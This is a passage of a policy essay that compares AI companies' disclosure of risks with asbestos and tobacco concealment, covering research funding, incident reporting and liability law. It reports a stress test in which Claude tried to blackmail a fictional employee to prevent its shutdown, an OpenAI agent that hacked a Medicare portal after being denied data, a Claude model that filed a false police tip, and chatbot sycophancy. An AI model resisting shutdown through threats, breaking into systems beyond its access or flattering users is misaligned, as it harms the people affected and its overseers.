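Wilson (2026) writes in *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* that the tobacco industry's pattern of paying for uncertainty also appears in leaded gasoline, asbestos, OxyContin, "and now social media and AI". This is wrong about asbestos in the 1930s, since Simpson wanted no discussion at all. It is more accurate for 1967, when Johns-Manville's staff were still calling the link between asbestos and lung cancer unproven. Wilson is mainly concerned with harm spread so thinly that nobody can trace it to a particular product. To illustrate this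 he needs leaded gasoline, because no single tank of fuel did a child measurable damage.

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to make the more modest claim that when an industry knows more about its risks than anyone else, the state should require disclosure and have outsiders verify it. They say outright that they are not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Their claim does not depend on the fourth step and would hold even if most AI companies were honest.

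In a November 2025 interview with *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies that stayed silent about dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not say so. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a stress test, disclosed by Anthropic itself, in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional employee into cancelling its shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei also said in the interview that he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies were making decisions about AI.

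Hardly anyone in this debate names Johns-Manville. Wilson only includes "asbestos" in a list, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues refer to "asbestos companies". One reason may be that so many writers on AI rely on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace manufactured doubt from tobacco to climate change. Casper and colleagues and Wilson both cite the book, and the Center for Humane Technology interviewed Oreskes for a podcast episode that it linked to AI. Yet the Johns-Manville record is better evidence than the tobacco record that a company will hide a danger from particular people it could easily warn.

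### Who pays for research on AI

In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) adds a concern about researchers' financial ties to industry to the tobacco argument. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88 per cent of the AI faculty, and 97 per cent of those in ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. Casper and colleagues cite the same study and add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

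These figures measure contact rather than influence, since one old grant counts as much as a current salary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how money could bias a field without anyone being dishonest. A company looks for scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it and funds them. They publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work. Drug companies did this in cardiology, where they backed researchers whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe. Readers could allow for the bias if they knew about the money, but often they do not. Meta lists more than a thousand people who have received its open grants and fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. (The comparison is rough because it sets people against papers.)

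Industry ties do not always decide what people write, though. Casper and colleagues complain that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The five included Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the California report, and Percy Liang, who became one of its senior advisers. That report covers the tobacco case at length and supports disclosure requirements, whistleblower protection and testing by outsiders. AI research also differs greatly from lead research under Kehoe, when critics had no data of their own for forty years. The closest parallel is research on users' conversations and unreleased models, which only the companies can do.

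### Reports of withheld research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give one example from a company's AI research, saying that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google maintained she resigned. Either way, the work reached the public, so the case is evidence of pressure on a researcher rather than of a hidden finding.

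Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. He told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a story in *Wired*. At least one other member of the team also left. Gizmodo, drawing on the same story, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable results, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. OpenAI told *Wired* that the team's analysis was rigorous and also covered where AI might cause disruption.

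Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and it describes reluctance to publish rather than a particular study that OpenAI suppressed. Economists outside the company can also measure job losses themselves, although they cannot see what people use ChatGPT for at work. Still, Cunningham wrote his message at the time and to people who knew the facts, which makes it better evidence than Roemer's recollection from decades later. The dispute was also not the first of its kind. When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that others at the company had already run into trouble over research they wanted to publish.

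Meyer (2026), a former chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, asks in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, an essay for the Capitol Forum, what OpenAI knew about its chatbots' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter users and agree with them) and when it knew. She says the company was aware of the problem before it released ChatGPT. She quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a model which never risked an uncertain statement would lack the "magic" that people like. Altman was defending a tolerance for errors, so his remark does not establish that OpenAI knew about the sycophancy before the release.

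Meyer is more persuasive about what should have happened later. OpenAI withdrew one version of its model for being too sycophantic and explained the decision on its blog. Meyer thinks it should also have told each person who had used that version which messages came from it. Kenneth Smith's advice not to tell men about their X-rays raised much the same issue, although an X-ray showed disease, whereas a record of flattering messages shows only exposure. In both cases, a public statement doesn't give people the information about themselves that only the company can provide.

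Meyer wants more states to follow Florida, which has sued OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts that suit among several that could make AI companies liable for harm. Any of these suits that reaches discovery could also produce the internal documents that the argument lacks.

### Asbestos in the walls

Some people compare AI to asbestos because it could be hard to remove, not because companies might conceal its harms. Removing asbestos costs a building's owner the same whether or not the manufacturer lied. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that the law professor Jonathan Zittrain makes the comparison because AI is extremely useful, sits unseen in everything, and will be very hard to clean up if it turns out to be harmful. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow makes a similar point about AI-written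 code, which he expects later programmers to spend years digging out.

Bjarnason, in *AI and Asbestos*, objects to excusing a harmful technology by pointing to its benefits, as campaigners against asbestos bans did when they promised cheaper car parts and water purification. Weinstein (2026), in *AI and Gasoline*, makes the related complaint that the industry knew of lead's dangers and of the alternatives, and chose lead because it was more profitable. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this corporate indifference and count it among the factors that make every other AI risk worse. An AI company could answer a charge of concealment by publishing all it knows, but to answer Bjarnason and Weinstein it would also have to explain why it went ahead.

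## Where the comparison fails and what would decide it

The most obvious objection to comparing AI companies with Johns-Manville is that AI companies already tell the public a good deal about the dangers of their products. Simpson thought that the less said about asbestos, the better. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he and Amodei signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly. The comparison may also fail because the worst harms from AI have not happened, and because courts may be even less able to remedy them than they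 were the harms from asbestos.

### Warnings and findings

Company documents support the objection up to a point. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge any of 24 risks from AI, from discrimination to misalignment (AI systems acting against the goals of their designers or users). They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded passages from 539 annual reports and other documents, and people checked every result. Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that the same was true of 62 per cent of the top 1,000. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged the most, averaging 8.1 risks compared with 2.9 for the whole hundred.

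But of those 13, eleven acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the hundred acknowledged that competition might push developers into releasing unsafe systems, which experts in a companion survey rated among the most severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly traded, so the figures can't show whether the companies whose leaders warn most loudly are as frank in their formal documents. The figures also count companies that recognized a risk without describing any response to it.

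The usual reply to the objection is that a general warning about AI does not disclose any particular finding or incident. The *Borel* judges made a similar distinction when they dismissed the vague warning on Johns-Manville's 1964 label. Most people can do little with a warning that AI might end the world, but a government agency can do a great deal if someone tells it that an AI system has broken into its website.

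OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia is a fair test of the comparison. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), one of its internal AI agents, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on messages tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at its public address for reporting security flaws, and wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

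At most eight weeks passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least four more before it told the agency. Only the weeks after it documented the breach could count as concealment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The same blog cites a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. That looks bad only if Altman knew about it. On the government's side, the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the news took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

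Anthropic's case was smaller. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, when they found the tip in their records, marked as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays another outlet's report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out, and the earlier delay was a failure of monitoring rather than concealment, though it still left the police uninformed.

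Both companies also published reports of other incidents. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Anthropic's October report included a model that had submitted forms on a government website. Anthropic did not name the website publicly but said it had notified every agency involved. Johns-Manville never volunteered anything comparable about its workers' X-rays. But the AI companies decided which incidents to publish and when, and outsiders can't compare the reports with the companies' internal records.

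In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes almost the opposite charge, that AI executives draw attention away from present harm by talking about future catastrophe. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the May letter's language about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the Act.

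The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the retreat. Some facts also fit poorly with a charge of bad faith. Altman gave his warning in 2015, when he had no AI product to protect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a great deal to protect in 2023, yet he said then that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. And the developers that Saeri and colleagues studied acknowledged discrimination, a present harm, far more often than misalignment. Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger when it concerns effects, because even a sincere warning about 2030 can crowd out a hearing about this year's chatbots.

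An auditor could settle much of this dispute by comparing a company's internal incident log with what the company reported, to whom and how quickly. If the log contained serious findings that managers had known about for months and kept from the people affected, it would provide the documentary evidence of concealment now missing from the case against AI companies. If logs and reports matched at several companies over several years, the charge of concealment would be hard to sustain.

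Governments are moving slowly towards such checks. In November Australia's government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), though the government did not release the underlying review's findings. Illinois has gone further by requiring the largest developers, from 2028, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and pay for yearly independent audits, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the law is mainly about catastrophes, so an auditor might never look at a false police tip.

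### Sick workers and forecasts

Johns-Manville had sick employees and pictures of their lungs. "AI risk" covers some harms that resemble asbestos disease and others that hardly do.

| | Asbestos disease | Harm to chatbot users | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Surveys, X-rays and autopsies, from 1930 onwards for asbestosis | Individual cases, lawsuits and some internal data | Forecasts, test results and small incidents |
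| Latency | About 20 to 50 years for the cancers | Probably weeks to years | Unknown, and the harm could be sudden |
| Who is exposed | Mostly workers | Users, including children | Everyone, whether or not they use AI |
| Who can check | Doctors with patients in the trade, but only the company for its own X-rays | Anyone can test the chatbot, but only the company sees the conversations | Outsiders can test released models, but only the company can test the rest |

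The comparison is weakest for catastrophic risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have not yet materialized, so nobody has base rates for them. They rely instead on the companion survey, in which 272 experts gave their judgements over three rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030 above 10 per cent if companies and governments took no further precautions. Other experts think such fears are greatly exaggerated. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. No company is hiding this disagreement. LeCun held his view while working for Meta, and Altman and Amodei hold views closer to Bengio's while running AI companies.

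A company could still hide evidence that bears on the forecast. In 1943 the claim that asbestos caused cancer was closer to a forecast than a finding, and the manufacturers still kept Gardner's mouse results from being published. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if its unreleased model did something dangerous in an internal test and it left the result out of its safety report. Uncertainty about the forecast would not excuse the omission, because outsiders would need the result to improve the forecast. The Medicare breach, in which an agent broke into a government server while researching medical spending, gave them some evidence of this kind. It was a small, real instance of what the forecasters fear, although it is little help in estimating the chance of anything larger.

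Harms to chatbot users are closer to the asbestos case. The victims are particular people, the company holds records about them that nobody else can see, and it could warn them individually, as Meyer wanted OpenAI to do about flattery. Saeri and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of the top 100 companies acknowledged the risk of overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on an AI system. Some users are children, who are less able than Borel was to decide for themselves whether to take a risk.

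Causation is harder to prove for chatbots than for asbestos. A lonely or depressed person may well turn to a chatbot for company, but nobody became an insulator because his lungs were already scarred. A high rate of distress among heavy users would therefore prove less than Merewether's finding that asbestosis became more common with years in the trade. A developer may also replace its model several times during a study, whereas asbestos fibres were as dangerous in 1960 as in 1930. On the other hand, the short latency of chatbot harms helps victims, who may be able to complain while the product is still on sale and the managers who released it are still in their jobs.

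A study like Merewether's would show whether the chatbot comparison holds. Researchers would need a company's logs to measure use, a defined injury, and information about users' health before they started using the chatbot. If the injury became more common with heavier use, and the company had seen the pattern first and said nothing, chatbots would be a close match for asbestos. For catastrophic risks, the equivalent evidence would be a serious accident that a company's own unpublished tests had predicted. That evidence would come too late to be much use, which is a good reason to make companies disclose test results in advance.

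### Whether courts would act in time

The Manville Trust paid only a fraction of each claim's value, even with a profitable company behind it. The damage from an AI catastrophe could be many times what any developer owns. The developer would then be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of those damages would deter it only weakly.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $2 billion safety measure would halve that chance. The measure is well worth its cost to society, because it prevents $5 billion of expected damage (0.5 per cent of $1 trillion). But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the measure saves it only $250 million in expected damages. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would not pay for the measure unless it stood to lose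 at least $400 billion. Real managers also care about their reputations and their own survival, so the example is exaggerated. A high share price would not solve the problem, because the price would collapse after the accident.

One proposal, borrowed from nuclear power, would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a limit, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. Because insurers would have their own money at stake, they would have reason to study how accidents happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and even lobby for stricter rules. When several developers judge the same risk differently, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. An insurer would give a second opinion on the risk, and the premium it set might stop that developer.

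How well this would work depends on the policy's limit. In the example above, with a limit of $100 billion, the safety measure would cut the insurer's expected payout, and presumably the premium, by about $500 million. That is twice the saving without insurance but only a quarter of the measure's cost, so the insurer would have to require the measure as a condition of cover. It might also refuse to sell cover at all, as Johns-Manville's insurers did in 1976, even though they had decades of disease statistics to work from.

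Illinois legislators considered moving in the other direction. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes two rival bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability when their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. The protection applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans. That bill would also set up a system for reporting incidents and make developers liable for serious harm to children. OpenAI defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro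 University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

The asbestos litigation gives a reason to agree with Weil. Borel's lawyers did not have the letters and could prove only negligence, so his widow would probably have received nothing under a rule that required recklessness. Such a rule would also favour a company that avoided learning about a danger over one that studied it and left a record.

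Neither bill has become law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent that bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, after extending the bill's deadline several times. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows that Anthropic's preferred bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media on 18 February. The legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, which requires the 72-hour reports and the audits. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. As DWT notes, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but gives victims no right to sue. The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a weak deterrent,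 and the law may do more good by getting information out than by punishing anyone.

Lawsuits could lead AI companies to disclose less about the dangers of their products. VandeHei and Allen write that product liability depends on what a company knew or could foresee, and punitive damages on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore create the most evidence against themselves, and VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They add that a developer could defend itself by citing its frequent warnings and its efforts to protect users as proof of good faith.

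The asbestos cases suggest that fear of liability would discourage internal tests and memos more than public warnings. Borel won compensation on the published medical literature alone, and Johns-Manville's private papers mattered mainly for punitive damages. By the same logic, Amodei's television interviews add little to a plaintiff's case, because anyone can read about the dangers of AI elsewhere. An internal test result or an engineer's memo about one model's effect on its users would add much more. A cautious lawyer could therefore discourage the tests and memos but leave the interviews alone, and the company would sound as frank as before. Compulsory reporting weakens this incentive because the company would have to disclose its results anyway, though it could still avoid running the tests.

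The first large verdicts against AI companies will show whether VandeHei and Allen are right. If safety reports afterwards contain fewer test results and fewer incidents, litigation will have compensated some victims but reduced the warnings available to others. If juries punish mainly the companies that withheld findings, lawyers will start advising disclosure. Nobody can test in advance how courts would cope with a catastrophe, but the insurance market could give an early indication. If insurers offered cover in the hundreds of billions of dollars, at prices that fell as a developer's precautions improved, the threat of damages would have some deterrent effect. If they refused, governments would have to rely on preventing the harm.
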